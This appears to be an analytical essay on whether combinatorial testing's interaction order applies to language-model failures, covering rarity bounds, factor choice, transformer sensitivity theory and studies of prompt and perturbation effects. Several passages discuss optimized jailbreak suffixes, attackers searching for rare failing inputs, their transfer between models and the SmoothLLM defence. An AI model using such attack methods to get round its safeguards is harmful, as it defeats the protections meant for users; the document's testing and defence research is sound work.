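If a failure occurs on one in a billion inputs and every factor has two levels, any combination that triggers it must involve at least 30 factors, because log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9. With ten-level factors, the minimum is nine. For two-level factors, the exact degree must also be at least 30, by O'Donnell's theorem on how rarely a low-degree function can be nonzero.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the factors stand for, so it holds after any recoding that keeps the levels equally common and the factors independent. The mismatch failure could drop to order one because it occupied half the cells. A failure under Swahili with role-play occupies a quarter of them, so no such recoding can turn it into a main effect. The single failing cell among twenty factors still has order twenty however we rearrange the million cells.

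Factors with many levels allow low orders, but testing them still takes many tests. If each token position is a factor with 50,000 equally common levels, a one-in-a-billion failure might depend on only two positions. Covering every pair of tokens in those two positions would then take 2.5 billion tests. In general, an array of strength *t* has at least *v*ᵗ rows, and the limit above makes *v*ᵗ at least 1/*p*. An array that is certain to catch the failure therefore needs at least 1/*p* tests, the number random sampling needs to catch it once on average. With that many random tests, the chance of catching a rare failure at least once is about 63%.

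To give a rare failure a low order with reasonable effort, testers need a factor with a rare level. The share of inputs that contain a combination is the product of the shares of its levels, which must be *p* or less. A one-in-a-billion failure could be a combination of thirty evenly split factors, three levels that each occur in one input in a thousand, or a single level that occurs in one input in a billion. Redescribing the factors can reduce the number in the combination, but the levels must then be rarer to keep the product as small.

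Testers do this all the time. Role-play in Swahili might make up one in a million user requests, but testers who can name both conditions can put each in half of their tests. A failure that needs both then occupies a quarter of the cells. The *p* that matters for the array is the failure's share under the testers' weights, so a failure can be very rare in use and still have a low order. Most of what combinatorial testing saves over sampling real requests comes from this step, before anyone builds an array.

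"Contains this suffix" is also a factor with a rare level, since only about one in 10⁴⁷ ten-token endings matches it. Someone who has the suffix can include it in half of the tests. If it works on every request, the failure becomes a main effect, and the first test with the suffix will reveal it. The factor is then useful for checking whether a repair worked or whether the next model fails in the same way. But the failure's order of one is not evidence that a low-strength array would have found it before the search did.

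A level can be rare and still be possible to list. Few users write requests in Basque verse, but a tester could think of that in a minute. The suffix is hard to list because only the model's response distinguishes it from the other endings.

### Three answers about what the order belongs to

The rarity limit gives a little support to the view that the order is a property of the system, since it sets a minimum that no recoding with evenly split factors can avoid. But for common failures the minimum is low, and the first assistant could have an order of one or two. Choosing between them requires saying which factors are the real ones. Tokens are a natural candidate for a language model because they are its input. But models divide text into tokens differently, so the same string can occupy eight positions in one model and eleven in another. The activations inside the model are another candidate.

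The recoding shows that the order depends on the description, but the description alone doesn't determine it. Once the testers have settled on Q and I, they could predict that the first assistant has no interaction, run four tests, and be wrong. Also, no choice of evenly split factors would give the single failing cell among twenty factors an order of two.

The remaining answer is that the order is relative to a factor model but objective once the model is fixed. Speed works this way. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and someone can measure either one wrongly. The theory of causation offers a closer precedent. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) reports that Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables and later dropped this relativity from his most general definition. As its title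 indicates, the paper favors keeping the relativity.

In the two-language example, each cell always passes or always fails, so it is easy to state what the interaction order is relative to. For a chat assistant, specifying the factor model is not enough, because a cell that passes on ordinary requests may fail once someone searches it for failures. An objective order therefore also requires a fixed method of producing realizations and, for triggering combinations, a fixed failure threshold.

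The relative answer is the most defensible of these, but an order found with one list of factors does not carry over to another without further argument. A maximum of six conditions in a database program is therefore not yet a reason to expect six in a chat assistant. The relative answer also gives every factor model an objective order, including silly ones. If the only factor is "this input makes the assistant fail", every system that sometimes fails has order one. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises a similar objection to Woodward's theory. She argues that, because the theory lacks effective limits on the variables, it either cannot prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations so general that they are "virtually vacuous".

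### Which factors to admit

A usable notion of order needs a rule about which factors testers may list. The table shows how four plausible requirements apply to factors from the examples.

| Factor | Can the tester set it? | Can someone name it in advance? | Is it stable across models? | Is it short to describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | yes | yes | plausibly | yes |
| The languages differ | yes, in two ways | yes | unknown | yes |
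| Contains a particular optimized suffix | yes, once found | no | sometimes | yes |
| Makes this assistant fail | no | only as a phrase | no | yes |

Requiring a short description excludes none of them. It would exclude an arbitrary scattering of failures, because specifying one set of cells out of all the possible sets for twenty two-level factors takes about a million bits, while specifying a ten-token suffix takes only about 156. The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. For example, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a longer phrase for green.

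There is some evidence that the risky combinations of damage are partly the same across models. Wan and Wang ranked their combinations by how often three other models had failed on them, then tested each Qwen model in that order. With 25 tests per question, they found about 80% of the questions that the model would get wrong under some combination, compared with 65 to 68% when they started with the strongest damage. However, optimized suffixes have sometimes transferred between models too, so stability across models does not clearly separate them from named factors. It is also an odd requirement for a test of one particular assistant, which may have a weakness that no other model shares.

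Requiring that testers be able to set each factor rules out the vacuous factor "makes this assistant fail", because nobody can set it to "yes" without already having an input that causes a failure. The requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a tester can assign a level without changing the input. Some of Wan and Wang's random edits had nothing to change in a short question, and only 384,069 of the 661,500 inputs planned for each model were distinct. The requirement still allows a known suffix as a factor, because anyone can append it.

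A reliable suffix is an excellent variable by Woodward's criteria. A tester can add or remove it without changing anything else, it is clear what adding it means, and failure follows almost every time. His criteria are meant for causal explanation, and the suffix does explain why a given request failed. But testers want to find failures they don't yet know about, and a factor can't help them do that until someone can put it on the list of factors to test.

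Only the requirement that factors be named in advance, then, separates language and role-play from the suffix. But whether a factor can be named in advance depends on what people know, which changes over time. Once somebody publishes a suffix, any tester can list it as a factor for the next model. Two teams who had read different papers could list different factors for the same assistant, follow the same rule, and correctly report different orders.

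## Why ordinary software fails on few conditions, and whether the reason carries over

The limit of six conditions comes from records of failures in web servers, medical devices, databases and similar programs. If those programs failed on few conditions because of how people write code, the limit may not apply to a language model, which learned its behaviour from text.

### The interaction rule

NIST calls the pattern the *interaction rule*. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 40% of the failures in a web server required only a single value, such as a file name over a certain length. Another 30% required two values together, and almost 90% in total required three or fewer. No failure in any of the systems surveyed required more than six.

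The numbers are even lower for medical devices, where two conditions or fewer were enough for 97% of the failures and none took more than four. But Kuhn and colleagues noted in 2004 that these figures cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports gave too little information to count the conditions. A failure that needs many conditions is harder to reproduce and describe, so the 233 missing recalls could well include more of them. Some of the highest counts in the browser and server data may instead be overestimates, because the researchers made conservative assumptions when a report left it unclear whether a condition mattered. NIST's early page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". By the time of NIST's *Our Research Program*, the maximum was still six after thousands of failure reports.

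Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe a check that did not rely on reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*. NIST wrote 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of a selected set of values. A pairwise suite of 702 tests found 27 failures, and a four-way suite of 1,818 tests found all 72 that the full set found. This is good evidence for the rule, though only for the values the testers selected.

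The same slides use "interaction rule" for the conditional claim discussed earlier, about what *t*-way testing achieves if no fault needs more than *t* conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* instead uses the term for the observation that one or two variables cause most failures. Only the observation helps testers choose *t*, and it needs fresh evidence for each new kind of system. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues called for many more studies of other classes of software.

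### Branches in the code

A program decides what to do next by checking conditions, mostly in "if" and "while" statements. In the ventilator described earlier, a faulty line might run only when the altitude and volume conditions both hold, whatever the other settings are. If most checks in a program mention only one or two variables, most faults should need only one or two conditions to trigger them.

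As evidence for this explanation, Kuhn and colleagues point to 7,685 such checks in avionics software. They say the number of variables per check seems to be distributed like the number of conditions per fault in untested software. Testing and use then remove the easy faults first, so a larger share of the remaining ones are hard to trigger. The comparison is only suggestive, because the checks and the faults come from different programs. The 2004 data also fit poorly with the idea that testing removes easy faults first, because failures found during development were harder to trigger than those in finished products.

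*On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs* (Czerwonka, 2013) offers a more direct test. Czerwonka generated 100 test suites at every strength from one to five for each of four small Windows programs, and recorded what share of the program's branches each suite ran. For fc.exe, which compares files, the best pairwise suite ran 68.09% of the branches with 81 tests, and the best five-way suite ran the same share with about 3,600. For find.exe, which searches files for text, suites that only included every value once could reach the maximum of 54.47%. For attrib.exe, which sets file attributes, the maximum rose until strength four.

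These results fit the idea that few conditions are enough to reach most branches. But about a third of the branches in fc.exe never ran at any strength, even though Czerwonka's factor model included every argument a user can supply. Those branches may depend on something outside the model, such as a disk error, or may be unreachable. If no listed value leads to a branch, raising the strength of the array won't make that branch run.

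Counting the variables in each check can also give too low a number. A faulty line inside three nested checks, each on two different variables, could need six conditions. And a single variable can depend on many inputs. When a shop's program checks whether an order total exceeds $500, the check uses one variable, but that total may be the sum of twenty prices. Kuhn and colleagues list such "value propagation issues" among their caveats to the rule, along with timing and the way testers divide values into groups.

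### Earlier doubts about the list of inputs

Software testers criticised pairwise testing long before language models. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, warned that it fails when testers choose the wrong values or don't know how the variables interact. Bach called combinatorial testing one of his favourite things, but thought the hype around the pairwise version "must be debunked". Grindal and Offutt (2007), in *Input Parameter Modeling for Combination Strategies*, proposed a structured method for turning a system's requirements into a list of factors and values, a step that many descriptions of the technique took for granted.

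A carefully built table can also give false comfort. In DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), a tester who had earlier promoted the method recalls a project that was a year late and in serious trouble. A senior manager said his pairwise table would impress the auditors. The tester then realised he had spent all his time on the table and had not yet used the product. When he did, he found so many serious problems that the pairwise tests were a waste of time at that stage.

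The list can also contain combinations that cannot occur. Czerwonka says in *Pairwise Testing in Real World* that test factors are rarely independent. His example is a disk-formatting program, where the FAT file system does not work on volumes over 4 gigabytes. If testers delete a test that combines the two, they may also lose a valid pair that appears in no other test, such as FAT with a particular disk arrangement.

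Choosing factors is especially hard when the input is text. NIST advises testers of a string search, which may have only one input, to use abstract properties of the string as factors, such as its length and whether it contains spaces or quotation marks. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a find-and-replace function and a real fault from a vulnerability database. The program overflowed when the search string and the replacement string were both one character long, which makes this a two-way failure. They list seven properties with 2,592 combinations and report that 19 tests cover all pairs. But the list has only one factor for string length, so a tester could cover every pair without ever using a one-character replacement, and would then miss the fault.

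Adding the length of the replacement string to the list would fix this. A tester could have thought of that beforehand, but not of an optimized suffix.

### From written checks to learned weights

Software failures have been low-order, so it is reasonable to apply the interaction rule to the program that runs a language model. A bug in that program, or in the tools and filters around it, may well need only a few conditions. The program multiplies numbers computed from the text by billions of learned numbers, called *weights*. Refusals and harmful answers, however, depend on the weights. Nobody wrote code that checks for Swahili or role-play, so there are no such checks to count.

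Neural networks contain something like a branch. In one common design, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and responds only if the sum exceeds a threshold. As in the shop's program, the check tests a single variable computed from many inputs. Suppose a unit adds up the signs of twenty factors. With a threshold of 19, it responds only when all twenty are +1, so the triggering combination has size twenty. With a threshold of −19, any one +1 is enough, so the triggering combinations have size one. Changing one learned number reduces the order from twenty to one without changing the code.

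Kuhn and colleagues say that the result of a traditional experiment is continuous and interactions typically raise or lower it, whereas a software test passes or fails and interactions affect the path through the program. A chat assistant resembles the traditional case in both respects. Role-play in Swahili changes the probability of a harmful answer, but the program performs much the same sequence of multiplications as for a plain English request.

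In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues limited their claim in ways that also exclude most uses of a chat assistant, because a conversation is a long sequence of tokens from a large vocabulary. The assistant's failures may still depend on only a few named factors, but the evidence from ordinary software gives little reason to expect this.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues cite that record when they propose combinatorial testing as a "holistic approach" to training and testing in machine learning. They expect it to scale to large input spaces and to catch problems that appear only when components work together. They acknowledge that a model's faults may not be reproducible, so testing each combination once may not be enough. Their experiments depend on a different idea, that a model is more likely to make mistakes on combinations missing from its training data.

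The experiment with rotated digits described earlier divided the test images into those whose pairs of levels had all appeared in training and those with at least one new pair. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49% of the first group and 18% of the second. This division would help a tester find difficult images, but the classifier also failed on many images with only familiar pairs. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only familiar pairs, and the classifier got 79% of those wrong. Turning a digit on its side clearly matters in ways that the factors did not capture.

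They also trained one classifier on digits rotated by 15 degrees and a second on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. On images with only familiar pairs, the second classifier was right 85% of the time and the first 75%. They attribute the improvement to better coverage. But the second classifier also had 12,000 training images rather than 9,000, and some of them showed digits rotated by 30 degrees, one of the three test angles.

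### A preference for insensitive functions

Research on transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, suggests another reason to expect simple behaviour. The *sensitivity* of a function at a given input is the number of positions where changing that position alone would change the output. Its *average sensitivity* is the mean sensitivity over all inputs. If the function outputs one particular bit of the input, its average sensitivity is one. If the output depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd, changing any single bit changes it, so the average sensitivity equals the length of the input.

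In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. Transformers with random weights were more likely than LSTMs to compute low-sensitivity functions. When trained on strings of bits, both types learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive ones. The transformers also learned functions that depended on only a few of the bits almost perfectly, even when some training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs overfitted. This is the closest thing to a learned version of the interaction rule, though the networks were small and the tasks artificial.

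*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. It proves that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input positions sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights move the network away from such a function, which makes it hard for training to find one. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) extended the experimental work to image and language tasks, and found that transformers were less sensitive to random changes in parts of the input than several other kinds of network were.

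Low average sensitivity does limit effect order. If we code outcomes as +1 and −1, then by a theorem in O'Donnell's textbook,

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · f̂(S)²,

where |S| is the number of factors in each term. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so if the average sensitivity is *A*, terms with more than *k* factors can account for at most *A*/(*k* + 1) of the total. With an average sensitivity of 1, for example, terms with more than ten factors account for at most one eleventh. But this is a statement about concentration, which doesn't limit the size of failure-triggering combinations. The table compares the two for assistants with twenty two-level factors.

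| The assistant fails when | Average sensitivity | Size of triggering combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play is on | 1 | 1 |
| The request is in Swahili and role-play is on | 1 | 2 |
| The request and the instructions are in different languages | 2 | 2 |
| An odd number of the twenty factors are at −1 | 20 | 20 |
| The request is in one particular cell | 0.00004 | 20 |

In the last row, the failing cell has a sensitivity of twenty, its twenty neighbours have a sensitivity of one each, and every other cell has zero. The average is therefore 40/1,048,576, or about 0.00004. No outcome that varies can have a lower average, because any division of the cells into passes and failures puts at least twenty pairs of neighbours on opposite sides. By this measure, an assistant that fails only when all twenty conditions are met is almost as simple as one that never fails, so a training process that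 favours low average sensitivity would barely favour the safe one.

The theory also concerns changes to one position in a text, while one of the testers' factors can change many positions at once. Translating a request into Swahili replaces nearly all of its tokens, so an assistant could be insensitive to almost every single-token change and still respond very differently to the translation. Low sensitivity to tokens therefore doesn't imply a low interaction order in the testers' factors.

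An average also gives a rare input very little weight, whereas an attacker may search for exactly that input. Kuhn and colleagues studied a simulated computer network that could deadlock under certain settings. They rate the risk of an accidental deadlock as low, but the risk of an attacker finding one as much higher, "because they are looking for it". (Their figure of 14 dangerous configurations in 31 million must be far too low, since random suites of 752 tests found more than ten on average, but their point about attackers doesn't depend on it.) Someone who optimizes a suffix is also searching deliberately, and needs to find only one that works.

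## What experiments on language models find when factors are fixed in advance

Interaction estimates differ a great deal between models, even when researchers test every model with the same factors, tasks and wording. The estimates therefore reflect the model as well as the testers' choice of factors. But each estimate is an average over many inputs, so it is a poor guide to which particular input will fail.

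### The same factors in different models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison in *SameFact*. They had six language models act as agents deciding whether to take an action, such as uploading a file. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, which makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model's *sensitivity* is how much more often it takes the action when the action is safe than when it is unsafe. For example, a model that uploads the file 100% of the time when a rule permits it and 60% of the time when the rule forbids it has a sensitivity of 40 percentage points.

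They then varied two features of the request. In the "checkpoint" wording, they told the model that its answer was only a decision and that nothing would follow. In the "natural" wording, they asked it to carry on with its work. Separately, they either limited the model to taking the action or stopping, or gave it an open choice that included other actions. The table gives each model's sensitivity in percentage points.

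| Model | Checkpoint, take or stop | Checkpoint, open | Natural, take or stop | Natural, open | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | 28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | 18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
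| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

The last column is the effect of restricting the choice under the checkpoint wording minus the same effect under the natural wording, without the halving used earlier. For Mistral, the restriction adds 9.7 points under one wording and subtracts 18.3 under the other. For DeepSeek, it adds 8.3 and 32.4 points, respectively. The checkpoint wording raised average sensitivity in every model, by between 8.4 and 29.3 points, but the interactions have opposite signs and none of their intervals includes zero. No one could have predicted this from the list of factors, so the interactions must carry information about the models.

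The order of the interaction still depends on what the testers record. Sensitivity is already a difference between safe and unsafe situations. If the testers instead recorded how often the model takes the action, and treated the safety fact as a third factor, the last column would measure a three-way interaction.

### What a "three-way" residual contains

Programmers often ask a model for code in a particular format, tell it to act as an expert and add that the task is urgent. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 combinations of three formats (free text, JSON and XML), three personas (none, a developer and a senior expert) and three degrees of urgency. Five OpenAI models attempted 164 programming problems under each combination.

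GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt and 79.3% when the prompt asked for JSON. If the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency had added up, it would have solved 85.4% with all three, but it solved 73.2%, 12.2 points less. Over the eight combinations that use all three kinds of instruction, the average shortfall was 7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 for GPT-4o. Two newer models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, exceeded the sum of the effects by 1.7 and 1.3 points. Jadhav and colleagues left out the fifth model, o3-mini, because its separate effects were too large for the calculation to be very meaningful.

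Instructions that helped separately mostly helped less together, a shortfall the paper calls "super-additive degradation". However, in 14 of the 16 triple combinations for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the model did at least as well as with a plain prompt.

They also call it a three-way interaction. But they subtract only the separate effects, so the remainder is the sum of three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. For GPT-4o, we can calculate one of the two-way interactions from the published figures. The model solved 130 problems with a plain prompt. Adding the separate effects of JSON and the developer persona gives a predicted score of 126 with both, but it solved 123, its lowest score in any condition. With moderate urgency added, the predicted score is 140, and it solved 139. The shortfall of one problem therefore combines a shortfall of three from the interaction between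 JSON and the persona with a net surplus of two from the other interactions. The experiment includes every condition needed to calculate each interaction for all the combinations, but the paper reports only the total.

The totals also have no confidence intervals. Each forecast includes the plain-prompt score once and subtracts it three times, once for each separate effect, so any error in that score counts twice. If the score were 2 points too low, all eight shortfalls would be 4 points too large. GPT-4o-mini's shortfall in all eight is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. In one direct test, its score dropped from 79.3% to 73.2% when the expert persona and moderate urgency were added to the request for JSON (*p* = 0.076). The difference between the model families is suggestive, but the evidence from *SameFact* is much stronger.

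### Predicting three changes from one and two

Testers hope to learn from low-order tests about combinations they haven't run. *TestifAI* checks this for four image models and one language model, RoBERTa, which decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For RoBERTa, the researchers replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors, and altered contractions and punctuation, each at five degrees of severity.

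Each kind of change has six degrees, counting "no change", so three kinds give 216 combinations. Of these, 91 are low-order, meaning they involve at most two kinds of change, and 125 involve all three. The method runs the 91 low-order combinations, fits a *random forest* (an average of many decision trees) to the outcomes, and uses it to predict accuracy in the rest. In the study, the overall error in predicted average accuracy was below 7%. The harshest region contains only combinations of three changes, none of which were used to fit the forest, and the largest error there for any of the five tasks was 10.9 points. Fitting the forest to low-order combinations also gave better predictions than fitting it to the same number chosen at random, with four kinds of change as well as three.

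That is good evidence that low-order tests are informative, but it doesn't directly estimate effect order, because a random forest can represent interactions of any order. It also concerns accuracy over at least a thousand inputs at a time, so a tester would know how many failures to expect but not which inputs would fail. The model can have 90% accuracy under each of two combinations and fail on entirely different inputs.

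### Words as factors

The interpretability work mentioned earlier measures interactions within a single text by masking (hiding) some of its words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a classifier's prediction from positive to negative, because "fails" is no longer negated. Methods that score one word at a time find that "never" and "fails" each contribute to the positive prediction, but miss that the effect comes from their combination.

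Kang and colleagues find such pairs by fitting a parity expansion with few coefficients to the model's scores. A classifier's score is the one it gives the positive class, and a text-generating model's score measures how probable the original answer remains.

A text of 1,000 words has about eight trillion groups of five words, so checking every interaction in turn would be impossible. Researchers instead choose which words to mask in each run so that the results give sums of coefficients. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, shifting the maskings changes the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. Error-correcting codes use the same mathematics to recover a garbled message. The search works only if large coefficients are rare, and even then a text of 100 words needs about 20,000 runs of the model.

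Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions among many words come with interactions among fewer of those words. They fit a series of decision trees, which tend to pick up the effect of one word before an interaction that includes it, and then convert the trees into a parity expansion. To check the assumption, they take the interactions with the largest coefficients in a fit, drop one word at a time from each, and count how often the smaller interaction also has one of the largest coefficients. This share averaged above 80% for 20 inputs from each of two tasks. The earlier assistant, which failed when the request and instructions were in different languages, would score only 50%, because it has a constant and a two-way term but no main effects.

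The 80% figure and the earlier finding about 200 coefficients come from two small models, the film-review classifier DistilBERT and CLIP, which matched captions to pictures using 60 to 85 words and image patches. Butler and colleagues also applied their method to two Llama models with eight billion parameters. These models answered questions about texts, with either sentences (64 to 128 per text) or words (256 to 512) as the factors. The fits predicted the Llama models' outputs better than a method that scores words or sentences singly, but the paper's main results don't give the 200-coefficient or 80% figures for these models.

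The low order of the interactions is also partly a result of the method. Kang and colleagues set their search to recover interactions of at most about five words, after observing that most were smaller. Their fits are therefore weak evidence that larger interactions are absent.

Like Butler and colleagues, Kang and colleagues check each fit on random maskings of the same input. A random masking hides about half the words. For a 256-word review, only about one in a billion hides 80 or fewer. A high score therefore means that the fit works for reviews missing roughly half their words, which are quite different from the text a user would send. Both groups also run a second check, in which they start from the intact text and remove the words that a fit identifies as most influential. Butler and colleagues found that this changed the output more than removing words chosen individually. The interactions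 they identified therefore seem to matter for the real text too, but each fit describes only one text.

### Small changes to the template

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether interactions stay stable when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When a model's answer changed between two templates, about half of its important interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8% kept both their sign and a similar size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

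Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words changed most, and those involving up to a third changed least. Qin and colleagues also found that interactions were more stable in larger models, in models with instruction training, and in prompts with worked examples. The improvement was mainly in the low-order interactions. Even the most stable model scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (every important interaction reversed).

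These results use a different kind of interaction from the parity terms. An *AND interaction* contributes to the output only if all of its words are visible. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. If *v* is the model's score with the given words visible, their interaction is

v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

AND interactions and parity terms can describe the same system very differently. If an assistant fails only when twenty conditions are all present, a single AND interaction of order twenty describes its failures, whereas the parity expansion needs more than a million terms of equal size, as shown earlier.

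The choice of AND interactions may also explain part of the instability. An interaction of *k* words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores. If a new template shifts each score by a small, independent amount, the interaction typically shifts by 2^(k/2) times as much, which is twice as much for two words and 32 times as much for ten. A parity coefficient averages the scores, so such shifts mostly cancel out. Kang and colleagues say they prefer parity terms because AND interactions amplify noise in this way. Qin and colleagues use a refined version of AND interactions that favours a few large terms, which might reduce the problem. Even so, their result suggests that high-order interactions measured in one template may not hold in another.

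### Questions that survive every single change

*M3-Test* shows how much an average can leave out. Wan and Wang tested four vision-language models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on the 400 combinations of damaged pictures and damaged questions described earlier. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The last column of the table covers the questions that the model also answered correctly under the 25 combinations of maximum damage.

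| Model | Questions kept | Failed under some combination | Share of combinations failed | Still failed elsewhere after passing the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% | 11.4% |

The Qwen models failed on about one combination in 200, but that rate alone does not show that more than a quarter of the questions were affected. The models typically failed several times on an affected question, with an average of about seven failures among its 400 combinations.

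These counts also imply that, for many questions, triggering a failure took three or four levels. As noted earlier, a question with fewer than 16 failures cannot have a triggering combination of only two levels when the kind and strength of each damage count as separate factors. Qwen2.5-VL had 1,111 failures across 155 affected questions, so at most 69 questions could have had 16 or more. At least 86 questions therefore needed three or four levels to trigger a failure. For Qwen3-VL, the same calculation gives at least 102 of 170 affected questions. In 37 of the Qwen2.5-VL questions, only one combination failed, so its trigger must include all four levels.

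A pairwise array is not guaranteed to find such failures, which helps to explain why the 25-test arrays found little more than half of the affected Qwen questions. The same number of tests chosen at random found 43 to 44%, so spreading the tests evenly helps somewhat. But the arrays did worse than starting with the most severe damage, and much worse than starting with the combinations on which other models had failed most often. Using other models' failures helped most when there were few tests. Ten tests chosen that way found about 70% of the affected questions, against 30% for the ten most severe. Failures were concentrated in particular kinds of damage, which a balanced array tests no more often than other kinds. Both Qwen models, for example, failed most often when a blurred picture was combined with keyboard errors in the question.

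Collecting the past results takes 327,000 to 420,000 runs of the other models, so this approach makes sense mainly for developers who already have those results. It also gives no guarantee for a new model with a weakness the others don't share.

### One text for each level

To swap letters for lookalike characters at the second level of strength, Wan and Wang's program selects each eligible word with a probability of 22%, then changes each eligible character in it with a probability of 40%. The level sets these probabilities, and a random seed determines which words and characters change. Each question has only one version at each level. A different seed would produce a different text at the same level, and the model might answer it differently.

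At the maximum level, the program changes more characters than at weaker levels, but not necessarily the same ones. A question can therefore fail at a mild setting and pass at the most severe. More than half of the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions that passed the 25 maximum combinations failed when the picture damage was at its maximum and the text damage was one level lower. The model may find the intermediate level harder, or the weaker text may have happened to change a letter that mattered. Testing one text per level is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

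This distinction can change the apparent order. Suppose that, for a certain question, blur combined with lookalike characters causes a failure in 20% of random versions at every strength. The failure rate then depends on two factors, the kind of picture damage and the kind of text damage. But an experiment with one version per combination would typically record about three failures scattered over the 16 strength settings. The strengths would appear to matter, so the triggering combinations would almost always have four levels. The counts of high-order failures above are therefore correct for the texts and pictures tested, but some of the high orders may be due to chance in which random versions were used.

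Testers could avoid this by drawing several versions of each combination and estimating a failure rate. Ten versions each would raise the number of combined tests per model from 600,000 to six million. Testers would also have to choose the failure rate at which a combination counts as failing, as in the earlier example with the chat assistant.

A model can give different answers to exactly the same input, even when it always chooses the most probable next token. Some of Wan and Wang's tests were meant to be different but had identical pictures and questions, and Qwen2.5-VL gave differing answers in 2,997 of 37,842 groups of these identical tests. Wan and Wang also reran every recorded failure of the Qwen models, one request at a time instead of in small batches, and about 90% failed again. When they reran an equal number of passing tests on the same questions, only 3 of 1,111 failed for Qwen2.5-VL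 and 7 of 1,098 for Qwen3-VL.

Passes greatly outnumber failures, so even a low rate of change among passes could produce many new failures. The affected Qwen2.5-VL questions had about 61,000 passing combinations. If 3 in 1,111 of these failed on a rerun, there would be about 160 new failures, compared with the 113 that disappeared. This rough estimate, based on three events, suggests that the broad result is more reliable than the exact list of failing combinations, and 151 of the 155 questions failed again under at least one of their recorded combinations. The questions with a single failure are the least certain, and they also have the highest apparent order. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 of these across the two Qwen models and judged 57 to be valid failures.

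The experiments with prompts have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each of their four conditions. Their confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of situations but not in the wording of the instructions, so the interactions have been shown only for those instructions. Jadhav and colleagues likewise wrote one text for each persona and each degree of urgency.

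In all of these studies, the researchers chose or generated inputs without searching for ones that would make a model fail. Wan and Wang protected numbers, negations and question words from editing, and two annotators agreed that all 300 damaged questions they checked had kept their meaning. Someone who wants a failure can instead keep drawing new versions of the same combination. If one version in 200 makes the model fail, 1,000 independent draws will include at least one failure more than 99% of the time, even if the single version in the testers' table passed.

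## How many tokens an optimized failure depends on

We can describe an optimized suffix by its characters or tokens, even though it doesn't appear in any table of languages, personas and picture damage. Each position in the suffix is a factor, and each character or token that could fill it is a level. The suffixes that researchers have studied have a high order in this description, because changing a few characters usually stops them from working. But failures missing from the testers' list can also be low-order. Single tokens and short planted phrases can make a model fail, and testers would not have listed those either.

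### Changing a few characters

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, randomly changed 5 to 20% of the characters in suffixes that an automated search had found for two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They inserted extra characters, replaced scattered ones, or replaced an unbroken run. At nearly every setting, the attack's success rate fell by at least half. With 10% of the characters changed, it fell below 1% for some of these methods, though the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which.

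SmoothLLM is a defence that exploits the fragility of optimized attacks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs them all, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Most copies of an attack no longer work after these changes, while most ordinary requests still do, though the answers are somewhat worse.

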